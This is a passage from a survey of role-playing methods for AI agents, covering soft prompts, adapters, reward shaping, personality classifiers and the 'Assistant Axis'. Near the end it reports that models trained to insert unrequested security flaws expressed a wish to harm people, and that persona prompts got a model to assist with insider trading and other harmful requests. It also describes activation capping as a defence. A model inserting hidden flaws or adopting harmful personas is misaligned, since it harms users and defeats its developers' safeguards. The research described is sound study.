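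But the comparison is weaker evidence for separate components than it appears, because the unmodified agent had no input identifying its character and so could not distinguish the thief's games from the adventurer's. Its failure shows that an agent needs some input identifying its character, but not that a learned vector works better than the word "thief". A fairer baseline would have been the same network with a written label in its input, much as the LIGHT-Quests agents used one network for all characters and took the character as text.

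The result for the random prompt is harder to interpret. With random numbers in place of a learned prompt, the agent collected 72.7 per cent of the adventurer's score on average, but the standard deviation was 37.5 points, so some games went well and others badly. Cui and colleagues suspect that something in the map leads the agent towards the adventurer's branch.

### Teaching the agent to be a rogue

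An agent that has learned to play two characters should find it easier to learn a third that resembles them. Cui and colleagues tested this with a rogue, a character who both steals and fights. They kept the thespian agent's weights fixed and added a small module that learns how much to draw on the thief and how much on the adventurer.

The module uses attention, a common way for a network to compute weights for its inputs. One small network processes the four parts of the observation, and another processes the characters' lists of action scores. Multiplying the results gives a weight for each character:

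S = softmax(h_O h_A / m)

p = softmax(α Sᵀ A)

In these formulas, h_O is the processed observation, A is the original scores, and h_A is the processed scores. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The constant m evens out the weights, and α sets how much each part of the observation counts. The rogue's probability of taking each action is p. The agent does this calculation once to choose the verb and again to choose the object.

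For example, suppose the rogue finds a troll beside some treasure, and the frozen agent gives these scores to taking the treasure, hitting the troll and going east:

Thief: (4, 0, 1)

Adventurer: (0, 4, 1)

If the module gives the thief a weight of 0.75 and the adventurer 0.25, the blend is

0.75 × (4, 0, 1) + 0.25 × (0, 4, 1) = (3, 1, 1)

After the last softmax, the rogue takes the treasure about 79 per cent of the time and chooses each of the other two actions about 11 per cent of the time. In another room, the module might reverse the weights, and the rogue would mostly fight. Doubling α would double the blended scores to (6, 2, 2) and raise the chance of taking the treasure to 96 per cent, so the rogue would be more decisive but explore less.

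The rogue also gets a new soft prompt. The researchers judge how well the rogue is doing by averaging its own value estimate with that of the old character that currently has the most influence. The frozen critic still predicts rewards for acts of theft or violence that earn the rogue nothing, so the researchers reduce the effect of the critic's errors on training.

### How quickly the rogue learned

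Cui and colleagues trained the module for only 3,000 steps, about 150 games for a competent agent and perhaps 40 for one that wanders. They used three maps. One put the thief's opportunities near the start, another put the adventurer's there, and the last alternated them. For comparison, they took the same already trained agent without the module and trained it further on the rogue's rewards, letting its weights change.

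The frozen agent with the module did better on all three maps, averaged over five training runs. On two maps, it reached its final level within 1,500 steps. The unfrozen agent needed about 15,000 steps to do as well, and it quickly lost its ability to play the plain thief and the plain adventurer. Relearning all three characters in rotation took it more than 40,000 steps. The frozen agent kept its old characters because training could not alter them.

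The module learned more slowly on the map with the thief's opportunities first. The researchers attribute this to the original training, which happened to end with games as the thief and left the agent slightly biased towards him. Early rewards for theft strengthened the bias, and the module was slow to learn that fighting was rewarded too. Further practice as the adventurer led to similar behaviour. The order in which the agent practised the characters still mattered, so they were evidently not quite as separate as the first results suggest.

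Blending the soft prompts themselves made the agent behave like whichever character had the larger weight, never like a combination of the two. By contrast, it is easy to write a combined persona, such as "a thief who enjoys a fight", that a language model can interpret. The thespian agent's soft prompts seem to work more like characters' names than like descriptions, and there is no reason a point halfway between two names should mean anything.

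Blending probabilities instead of raw scores also worked less well. In the troll example, converting each list into probabilities before weighting them and applying the last softmax would give 47, 29 and 24 per cent, so the rogue would often walk away from both the treasure and the troll.

The rogue is a favourable test for this method because the thief or the adventurer had already learned to do everything it does. One version of the paper describes the rogue's rewards as the union of the thief's and the adventurer's, while the workshop version describes them as a subset. The rogue's maximum score of 47 is lower than either original character's, which fits a subset better. A healer who neither steals nor fights would be a harder third character, since the module can only blend the thief's and the adventurer's preferences.

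### What one map and two characters can establish

These experiments show that one network can hold two separate characters if someone has written a reward for each, but not that it must store them separately. Changing from the thief to the adventurer changes both the soft prompt and the list of scores, and the index on W in the formula suggests that those weights may change too. Cui and colleagues did not try the thief's prompt with the adventurer's scores, or a single list of scores with two prompts, so the contribution of each part is unknown. The random prompt harmed the agent's play, which suggests that the prompt has some effect, but the network was not trained on random vectors, so one might have disrupted it anyway.

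The characters are also simple. The agent does not speak, and its thief has no history, fears or family, only a list of acts that earn rewards. To play all of LIGHT's characters this way, someone would have to write such a list for each one and let the agent practise it. A user who wanted a kinder thief could not edit the soft prompt and would have to change the rewards and train again.

*A Mixture-of-Experts Approach to Few-Shot Task Transfer* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2024), a follow-up also set in LIGHT, separates the characters completely by giving each known one its own frozen network, or expert, trained on rewards derived from a story. For a new role, it adds an untrained expert to learn whatever the role requires that the others cannot supply. The final scores are the average of the new expert's scores and a weighted blend of all the experts' scores, so the new role no longer has to be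 a mixture of old ones.

This design can end up giving one expert all the influence. Before blending, the agent multiplies each expert's proposals by the reward that expert predicts. If the thief's network predicts 10 points and the adventurer's predicts 2, the thief's proposals start with five times the influence. When one of them earns a reward, the blending module gives the thief even more weight, until the other experts have no influence. An expert whose rewards come late in the game may never gain any, a problem the researchers call expert starvation. To counter this, they made the agent try random actions more often and added a term to the training objective. They report that the combined agent collected more reward in a new role before any practice, and learned the role in fewer steps.

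### Adapters for large language models

A whole copy of a large language model for each character would take up a great deal of memory. Researchers therefore often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Where the original layer computes W₀x, the adapted one computes

h = W₀x + (α/r) B A x

Here A and B are long, thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, or rank, and α is a scaling constant. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r equal to 4, A and B together hold 32,768, or 0.2 per cent as many. Switching characters then requires changing only A and B.

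Yu and colleagues' system, Neeko, gives each character its own slice of a larger adapter, and training on one character changes only that character's slice. A gate selects the slice by comparing the user's request with a stored vector for each character, so the user can ask for the evil wizard in *Harry Potter* without naming Voldemort. The gate selected the correct slice every time for the characters used in training.

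The researchers used nine characters, with about 1,600 scenes each, and had GPT-3.5 rate the performances from 1 to 7. These are some of the results for versions of LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column averages seven ratings, including three that the table leaves out:

| Method | Behaviour | Speaking style | Knowledge of the character's world | Stability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
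| Prompt only | 5.85 | 5.40 | 5.08 | 3.04 | 5.35 |
| One adapter for all characters | 6.23 | 5.00 | 5.46 | 3.05 | 5.54 |
| One slice per character (Neeko) | 6.12 | 4.96 | 5.68 | 3.17 | 5.61 |
| One whole model per character | 6.21 | 4.71 | 5.75 | 2.99 | 5.62 |

Training helped, but giving each character its own component added little. The shared adapter did slightly better than Neeko in behaviour and speaking style, the two areas that should have suffered most if sharing weights blurred the characters' personalities. This was also true with a different base model, ChatGLM. Neeko did better in knowledge and stability, which is how well an agent stays in character over a long conversation. On ChatGLM, its stability score was 4.01, against 3.67 for the shared adapter. Separate full models for the characters gained almost nothing over Neeko's slices and took up 108 gigabytes, compared with under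 14 for Neeko.

Yu and colleagues also tested switching within a conversation, using 90 five-round dialogues in which the agent changed character every round. Neeko scored 5.87, the shared adapter 5.83 and the prompted model 5.67. A difference of 0.04 on a seven-point scale, from one judge and 90 dialogues, is no real evidence that separate adapters switch better than a shared one. This may be unsurprising, because changing adapters leaves the old character's lines in the conversation.

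For a character outside the training set, Neeko can blend the existing slices, much as the thespian agent blends scores for its rogue, or train a new one. The researchers held out one character to test both methods. Blending needed no new data and averaged 5.57, a new slice averaged 5.62, and a prompted model with no training on any character averaged 5.53. The blend was worst at speaking style, scoring 4.27 against the prompted model's 6.02. The new slice showed a clearer benefit in ratings by three graduate students, who judged only knowledge. They gave it 4.72 to 4.77 on the three knowledge scales, and the prompted model 3.98 to 4.38.

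### Too little of each character

A character with its own adapter learns only from its own lines, and many characters have few. It must also learn separately what every character needs, such as how to answer a question in a sentence or two. These drawbacks could not show up with the thief and the adventurer, because each had thousands of games to practise in.

In *HyCoRA*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by making only half of the adapter specific to each character. All characters share matrix B, but each has its own matrix A. A small network generates A from the character's identifying number. This network trains on every character's lines, so a character with little data benefits from the others' data. Another training objective moves each character's vector closer to that character's replies and further from other characters' replies.

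Their data came from RoleBench, a collection of questions and in-character answers for 5 Chinese and 95 English-language roles. They scored answers mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the same order. With ChatGLM2-6B as the model, the Chinese roles scored as follows:

| Adapter | General questions | Questions about the character |
|---|---|---|
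| A and B both shared | 50.22 | 30.14 |
| A shared, B separate | 49.78 | 30.25 |
| A separate, B shared (HyCoRA) | 50.69 | 30.71 |
| A and B both separate | 48.89 | 30.02 |

Fully separate matrices did worst, even though a common network generated them. The fully shared adapter had some advantage because its prompt included a written description of the character, while the others received only a number. Still, more separation did not mean better imitation. HyCoRA also beat fully independent adapters for most of the five Chinese characters on a different model, Qwen2-7B. On general questions, for instance, the third character scored 54.33 with HyCoRA, 52.35 with Neeko and 49.46 with its own ordinary adapter.

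ROUGE-L measures matching words, so it is a weak measure of how well a model plays a character. In one printed example, the Monkey King, the hero of a classic Chinese novel, is asked how many justices sit on the US Supreme Court. With the shared adapter, he cheerfully answers nine. With HyCoRA, he first protests that he knows only the gods in heaven, the demons below and the human world, which is much more like him, but he then gives the same answer.

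A result from reinforcement learning suggests that separate components might help more as training goes on. Teams of language-model agents have mostly shared one model and received their roles in prompts, as *Stronger-MAS* (2025) notes. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared a shared adapter with separate ones for two jobs, searching for information and writing an answer from it. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, perhaps because each job taught the model something useful for the other. The separate adapters later overtook it, and the gap widened. If the same holds for characters, a minor character with fifty lines belongs in a shared component, while a lead with thousands may benefit from its own.

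The explanation offered there is that separate adapters reduce interference between the jobs, but other explanations are possible. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) points out that sharing an adapter also changes how many updates each role receives and whether the roles share the optimiser's running statistics. Separate adapters might perform better partly because of these differences. Searching and writing also have different measures of success, whereas a model can learn to play both a king and a servant from the same objective of predicting what the character says next.

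### Adapters against descriptions

Few experiments compare per-character adapters with good written descriptions on the same model. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE-Tree*, did so with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the main characters of *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*, six from each. The model had to produce a character's next line. GPT-4.1 rated from 1 to 5 how well the line fitted the character's profile and the conversation, and a separate program measured its similarity in meaning to the real line. The averages were:

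| How the model received the character | Fit with profile | Fit with conversation | Similarity to real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile or adapter | 2.33 | 3.32 | 0.268 |
| One adapter per character | 2.38 | 3.14 | 0.283 |
| One adapter for all | 2.27 | 3.43 | 0.283 |
| Adapter generated from a profile | 2.40 | 3.41 | 0.276 |
| Rewritten profile in the prompt | 2.99 | 3.47 | 0.275 |
| Updated profile in the prompt | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.314 |

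Giving each character an adapter barely improved the fit with the profile, and made the lines fit the conversation less well than giving the model no character information. A written profile did much better on both. The first column is somewhat unfair to the adapters, because the judge checked each line against a profile that only the prompted models were given. In the last column, which doesn't have this problem, the per-character adapter beat the rewritten profile. But the single adapter shared by all characters did just as well, so the improvement probably came from learning how people talk in these stories, which doesn't require a separate component for each character.

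Descriptions have to be well written to have this effect. When Tang and colleagues put the original profiles into the prompt without rewriting them, the score for fit with the conversation fell to 2.77, well below the score with no profile. Using text also takes more computation at every turn. The average prompt was 1,736 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) with the updated profile, compared with 372 with the adapters.

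The updated profile did best because characters change. Early in *Friends*, Chandler Bing is sarcastic and afraid of commitment, and by the later seasons he is a husband who trusts his wife. An adapter trained on the early seasons would keep producing jokes about marriage until someone retrained it. Tang and colleagues keep separate entries in the profile for facts that never change, lasting traits, developments within a scene and current mood. A single important event can alter a relationship, but the personality entry changes only with evidence from at least 16 episodes.

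One possible compromise is a network that generates an adapter from a character's profile, so that editing the text changes the weights. Tang and colleagues also tried this, and the scores for fit with the conversation and similarity to the real line were nearly the same whether the generator received the original, rewritten or updated profile. They conclude that the generator compresses away the details that distinguish one version of a character from another.

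### Putting the world in the weights

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes models that a games laboratory at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, built for a game based on a novel. The laboratory compared training a LoRA adapter with retraining all the weights of Qwen3-8B. The adapter easily learned to follow a profile and format actions correctly, but it absorbed little of the novel's setting, relationships and rules. A higher learning rate helped it absorb more but caused obvious overfitting. The laboratory gave up on adapters and retrained the whole model.

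However, it used one network for all the characters rather than a model for each. The network learned the novel's world, and a written template specifies which character to play. The training conversations covered 12 characters from the novel and 13 invented ones. The template also describes the player and the player's relationship to the character, so the character uses a nickname for a friend and is formally polite to a stranger. It can also specify reactions to particular events, such as the player mentioning a certain word.

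To make the model attend to the template, the laboratory removed from each training example any profile detail that the character never displayed in that conversation. Otherwise, the model would learn to ignore such details, for example when a profile mentioned a fear of water that the character never showed. Models trained on the filtered profiles stayed in character more consistently than those trained on the full ones. However, retraining every weight weakened the model's other skills, such as calling software tools, which the game also needed. The laboratory therefore trained the original Qwen3 to imitate the role-playing model, aiming to add the characters and their world without losing those skills.

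## Steering actions with rewards and personality classifiers

Written personas and soft prompts are both inputs to the network. A designer can also give an agent a character without changing the inputs, by changing its rewards or the scores it gives to actions. The network then receives no information about which character it is playing, but its behaviour may still suit that character.

### Turning a story into a reward

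The simplest way to do this is to write a list of rewards by hand, as Cui and colleagues did for their thief and adventurer. *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with a short example story. In its story for a thief in LIGHT, a cowardly man searches the wealthy part of town, takes gold bars from a manor, steals a small sack of gold from the sermon hall and leaves through a meadow.

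A program turns the story into a knowledge graph of the kind that the thespian agent uses. "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for example, becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). The agent builds a similar graph of the game world as it plays, and earns a bonus whenever a new fact in its own graph matches one in the story's. Its total reward at step t is

r′ₜ = rₜ + α n ρ + β eₜ

Here rₜ is the game's own reward, n is the number of new matches, ρ is the bonus for each match, and eₜ rewards the agent for discovering anything new about the world. The constants α and β weight the two extra terms. The story's graph does not record the order of events, so the agent must learn the order by trial and error. If the story mentions coffee and the game has none, the agent never earns that bonus.

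Peng and colleagues wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum, and trained an agent on each. They told readers which persona to look for and showed them two game transcripts, one from the agent trained on that persona's story and one from an agent trained on another's. Readers picked the right transcript 58 per cent of the time for the thief and 73 per cent for the thug, with the other two in between. Between 12 and 24 per cent picked the wrong one, and the rest could not tell. All four agents reached the end of the game every time.

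People could therefore recognise a character from its actions alone, at least when the characters were this different. But the thief is cowardly and stealthy only in the story, and the agent earns the same bonus for taking the gold boldly. Each new character also needs a new story and another round of training.

### Adding a trait to an action's value

In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) steered agents with personality traits. Their system, PANDA, uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. A separate generator proposes the actions. For example, when the player of *Zork I* is up a tree beside a nest holding a jewelled egg, the proposals include "take egg", "throw egg at nest" and "eat nest".

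A classifier then labels each proposal as high, neutral or low on a given trait. Similar classifiers can re-rank lines of dialogue, but this one changes the value of an action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + γ C(s, a | p)

In this formula, p is the trait, and C is 1 for high, 0 for neutral and −1 for low. The weight γ is 2 for an agent that should be high in the trait and negative for one that should be low.

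Suppose that an agent outside the house in *Zork I* values waiting at 5 and opening a window at 4. The classifier labels opening the window as high in openness, the trait of people who are curious and like new experiences, and labels waiting as low. For an agent that should be high in openness, the values become

Open window: 4 + 2 × 1 = 6

Wait: 5 + 2 × (−1) = 3

The agent turns these values into probabilities with a softmax. (The paper's formula has Q where it presumably means Q′, since otherwise the classifier would not affect the choice.) With only these two options, an agent with no trait would wait 73 per cent of the time, while the high-openness agent would open the window 95 per cent of the time. For a low-openness agent, the values would be 2 for opening the window and 7 for waiting, so it would almost always wait.

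The trait can change the gap between two actions by at most 4 points. If waiting were worth 10 points, even the curious agent would usually wait.

### Learning personality from living rooms

The classifier covers eight traits. Five are the "Big Five" of personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other three are the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people for one's own benefit).

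To get training data, Lim and colleagues started from two standard questionnaires and had GPT-4 write ten descriptions for each trait, five high and five low. GPT-4 also listed 300 everyday places, and then wrote five sentences for each combination of description and place:

80 × 300 × 5 = 120,000

The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to label sentences about behavior with personality traits. For example, someone low in openness always sits in the same spot on the living-room couch, and someone high in psychopathy disconnects the WiFi to punish a roommate who streams too much. The researchers then used the model to label people's actions in dungeons and submarines.

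Some of the labels in the printed examples are hard to defend. In *Seastalker*, the player is in the pilot's seat of a submarine whose reactor is off and open, and "put capsule in reactor" is labeled as high openness, though a competent pilot low in openness would do the same. In *Infidel*, picking up a ruby is labeled as high narcissism.

### Curiosity pays in text adventures

Lim and colleagues tested PANDA on Jiminy Cricket, a collection of 25 text adventures that Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) introduced in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* to study whether agents behave morally. The games come from Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, and include all three parts of *Zork*. Together they have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. *TextQuests* (2025) uses the same games to test large language models.

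The researchers trained an agent for each trait at each level, 16 in all, and one with no trait. In ten of the games, every kind of agent failed to score in over 90 per cent of attempts. These are the average scores for the other 15, on a scale where 100 is a perfect game:

| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Extraversion | 5.6 | 5.7 |
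| Agreeableness | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Neuroticism | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Psychopathy | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Machiavellianism | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Narcissism | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| No trait | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In 11 of the 15 games, the high-openness agent scored higher than the agent with no trait, and the low-openness agent scored lower. The high-openness agent's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The high-psychopathy agent also beat the agent with no trait (p = 0.035), but one such result is not surprising when testing eight traits. No other trait reliably raised the score. The size of the openness effect is less certain, because the full results in the appendix give the low-openness agent higher scores in most games, with an average of about 5.0.

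Most of this effect probably comes from the design of the games. Text adventures hide rewards in distant rooms and closed containers, so an agent that explores and opens things will find more of them. When GPT-4 labelled the moves in expert walkthroughs of all 25 games, high openness was the most common label. Lim and colleagues take this as support for their result, and it does explain why openness helps. But a plain bonus for exploring, like the one in Story Shaping, might have raised the score just as much, and they did not compare the two.

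A higher score is also weak evidence that an agent is in character. If the designer wants a timid hermit, the agent that stays near home and scores 4.4 may play the part better than one that scores higher.

### When the steering classifier also does the labelling

To check that agents behaved as intended, Lim and colleagues used the classifier again. They counted the moves that it labelled high and low for an agent's trait, relative to the same counts for the agent with no trait, and subtracted one ratio from the other. The result should be positive for an agent that is meant to be high in the trait and negative for one that is meant to be low. These are some of the results from the first and last 50 games of training:

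| Agent | First 50 games | Last 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| High openness | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Low openness | −1.00 | −0.17 |
| High conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| High Machiavellianism | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| High psychopathy | −0.18 | −0.31 |

Fifteen of the 16 agents shifted in the intended direction, the exception being the one steered toward high psychopathy. This is weak evidence that they followed a character, because the researchers had raised the value of exactly the actions that the classifier labels as fitting the intended personality. If the classifier mistakes greed for curiosity, a greedy agent will be scored as curious. The result mainly shows that the adjustment was large enough to affect the behaviour of those 15 agents.

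For most agents the effect also faded with practice, and for Machiavellianism it almost disappeared. Lim and colleagues explain that the trait matters less as the policy network improves. In the formula, γ stays the same while the agent learns that some actions are worth far more points than others, so the points increasingly outweigh the trait.

Some of the evidence comes from the game's own records and does not depend on the classifier's labels. In *Zork I*, the high-openness agent visited an average of 1.2 places far from the start per game, compared with 0.8 for the agent with no trait and 0.3 for the low-openness agent. However, the low-extraversion and high-neuroticism agents also averaged 1.2, so these averages alone cannot distinguish the high-openness agent from either of them.

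They also looked at moments in the walkthroughs where GPT-4 labelled the expert's move as high in psychopathy. Given ten possible actions, the high-psychopathy agent chose such a move 25.5 per cent of the time and the low-psychopathy agent 1.4 per cent. This is a better test, although GPT-4 also wrote the classifier's training sentences. When GPT-4 labelled the walkthroughs, its prompt included only the command, not the situation. One of the paper's examples of high psychopathy is "kill troll with sword", typed just after the troll's axe has grazed the player's arm.

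When three people played the games, their choices matched those of the high-psychopathy agent most often, at 28.8 per cent. The psychopathy label seems more likely to pick out actions the games require than ruthlessness in all three players. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives its annotator, a separate language model, the eight steps before each action as context, which should help it distinguish self-defence from cruelty.

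### Independent labels and human writing

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose method PANDA adapts, avoided the circularity by measuring their results with hand-made labels. They steered the agent by lowering the value of any action that a classifier labelled immoral. A group of students had spent six months making the separate labels, reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally significant events. By these labels, the steering reduced immoral behaviour from 3.13 to 1.90 per game, while the agent completed about as much of each game as before. When the researchers steered with the hand-made labels instead, the figure fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining immoral behaviour was due to the classifier's mistakes. A comparable set of labels for openness would show how often PANDA's classifier mislabels game actions.

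Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, also had separate labels, combined from several expert annotators. They worked with other text games and left the trained agent's network unchanged, mixing its action probabilities with a classifier's during play:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_game(a) + α P_classifier(a)

An agent trained only for points killed characters 62 per cent more often than one that acted at random. When the classifier's weight, α, was set to 1, the classifier made every choice and the agent killed half as often as the random one, but its share of the available points fell from 29.7 to 11.9 per cent, about what random play earns. The same method can also make an agent behave worse. Although the method concerns ethics rather than characters, it would suit an agent that has to switch roles. A designer could change the classifier or its weight at any time, whereas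 PANDA needs a newly trained agent for each trait.

PANDA's classifier did poorly on human writing. It correctly labelled every item on one of the questionnaires behind its training data and 83 per cent of the items on a questionnaire it had not seen, but only 51 per cent of a set of personal essays by people who had taken a personality test. Guessing at random among high, neutral and low would score 33 per cent. But *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) lists the essays' labels, which are only high or low and split almost evenly, so answering "high" every time would also score about 51 per cent.

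The task is hard. Di Cursi and colleagues report that the best earlier systems scored 55 to 65 per cent on these essays, and an essay about someone's week may reveal little about their personality. Still, the classifier seems to have learned to recognise sentences that resemble questionnaire items, and "open window" is not much like a questionnaire item.

### A trait is less than a character

Even a perfect classifier would leave out most of a character. LIGHT's servant cannot read, obeys the king and misses a family, and the eight traits cannot express any of this. PANDA's agents also all have the same goal of scoring points. The trait affects how they pursue it, but none of them has a motivation of its own, like the dragon's wish to get its egg back.

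Even in people, personality traits only weakly predict particular actions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) cites a correlation between trait and behaviour that rarely exceeds 0.20, so a trait usually accounts for no more than about 4 per cent of the variation in what people do. The same study gave language-model agents personas meant to vary their willingness to take risks. Personas built from Big Five statements produced a narrower range of risk attitudes than the study's main set of personas, and unintentionally changed how the agents learned.

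Lim and colleagues acknowledge that real people combine many traits, whereas each of their agents has one, and suggest combining traits in future work. A designer could do this by adding a term to the formula for each trait. But when they compared the non-neutral labels on the agents' moves, openness and extraversion had a correlation of 0.92. A curious introvert would therefore receive both a bonus and a penalty for many of the same actions, and the two would cancel out.

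## The view that the model keeps a default character

On the third view of role-playing, a chat model keeps its default character whatever role it receives. Even when its prompt contains no persona, the model is polite, eager to help and careful about what it will discuss. An agent that has learned only to score points in *Zork I*, by contrast, has no personality until a designer adds one. On this view, an assigned role is a shift away from the chat model's default, and a distant role, such as a ghost or a poisoner, is harder to play than a nearby one, such as a tutor.

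### Role-play all the way down

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an account without a default character. A language model predicts the next word of a text. If the text begins by describing a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. If it describes a thief, the most likely continuation is what that thief would say. The conversation then adds to the description and can overwrite it, so a user may get the model to play a character that its designers never intended.

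A short thief persona fits many different thieves, and the model does not choose one of them at the start. Each line it writes rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it cannot have chosen one in advance.

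One can write this as a weighted average over characters:

P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) P(a | c, x)

In the formula, x is the text so far, a is the next line, and c runs over all the characters who might be speaking. The formula describes only behaviour, so the network need not store anything like a list of characters. The helpful assistant is one character in the sum and has no special status. There is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM" behind the characters.

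A base model has learned only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and say it is unclear how well the account holds after the further training that produces a chat model. The default-character view is about the effects of that further training.

### A character that training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, present a version of this view that keeps much of the earlier account. They propose that a base model can simulate many characters, and that further training, called post-training, selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its personality. In the formula, post-training raises the Assistant's weight P(c | x) whenever x looks like a conversation with a user.

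Proponents of this view cite a side effect of training. A model trained to put security flaws into code when users have not asked for them may also start to express a wish to harm people. This does not happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but only a malicious or careless person would write it unasked. The training seems to change what kind of person the Assistant is, not just how it writes code.

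How fully the model can play another character depends largely on which part of the formula post-training changes. If it changes only the weights on the characters, a clear enough persona can overcome the Assistant's higher starting weight, and the model will play a king fully. But post-training may also change P(a | c, x), which determines how the model plays characters other than the Assistant. The model would then play every king somewhat like the Assistant, however good the description.

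### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character inside three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). For every token a model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers treated these lists as points in a space and examined where the points for different roles lie.

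They used 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and whale. With five prompts for each role and 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, each role produced 1,200 responses. Another language model judged whether each response took on the role fully, took it on partly while still claiming to be an AI, or did not take it on. For each role k, the researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over the full performances to get a role vector rₖ. They averaged the activations from the model's ordinary answers to the same questions to get a default vector a. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

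v = a − (1/K) Σₖ rₖ

where K is the number of roles. If each role is a displacement from the default, so that rₖ = a + dₖ, then v is the average displacement with its sign reversed. A high projection onto v means that the model is close to its default state.

One can compute such an axis for any set of roles, so its existence proves little. Better evidence comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction among the role vectors was similar to v, with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other. The default assistant lay 3 per cent of the way in from the consultant end of this direction, but at least 27 per cent of the way in from either end of each of the next nine.

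The design of the analysis may partly explain this finding. Many roles contributed two vectors, one from responses in which the model fully played the role and one from responses in which it still called itself an AI. Some of the variation among the vectors was therefore bound to reflect how assistant-like the model's behaviour was.

The researchers also changed the activations directly, by adding or subtracting a multiple of v as the model wrote. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers moved its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. When playing a software debugger, it first gave its name as Qwen. With the activations moved, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience, and with them moved further, it prayed to the god of the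 code.

So the default character keeps the model from fully playing some roles, and weakening it helps up to a point. But changing the activations may not be necessary, because a persona description that included the economist's birthplace might have worked just as well.

The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models completed "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently based the Assistant largely on helpful people described in the pretraining data.

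### Which conversations move the model

To see whether the model stays at its default, Lu and colleagues gave it no persona in its prompt and had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

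The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the latest message than on where it was before. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept it near the Assistant. Emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice and questions about what the model experiences moved it away.

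Ordinary questions can move a model from an assigned character back toward its default one. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and at first it readily complied. The user then asked for several explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs.

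### Holding the model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the model from moving too far, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the projection is 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4v and brings the projection up to 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

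The researchers tested this on 1,100 prompts that gave the model a harmful persona, such as an eco-extremist, and then asked for something harmful. Capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

None of these tests measures role-playing. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped model still accepted the part of the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused. That behavior is desirable in a chatbot, but it would be a problem for a game designer who needed the broker to be crooked.

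A role's position on the axis also leaves out much about the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers.

The default may not be a single character. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains little of the difference. A cap set in English would alter the model's role-free behaviour in each of the other 30 languages.

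### What a role keeps of the Assistant

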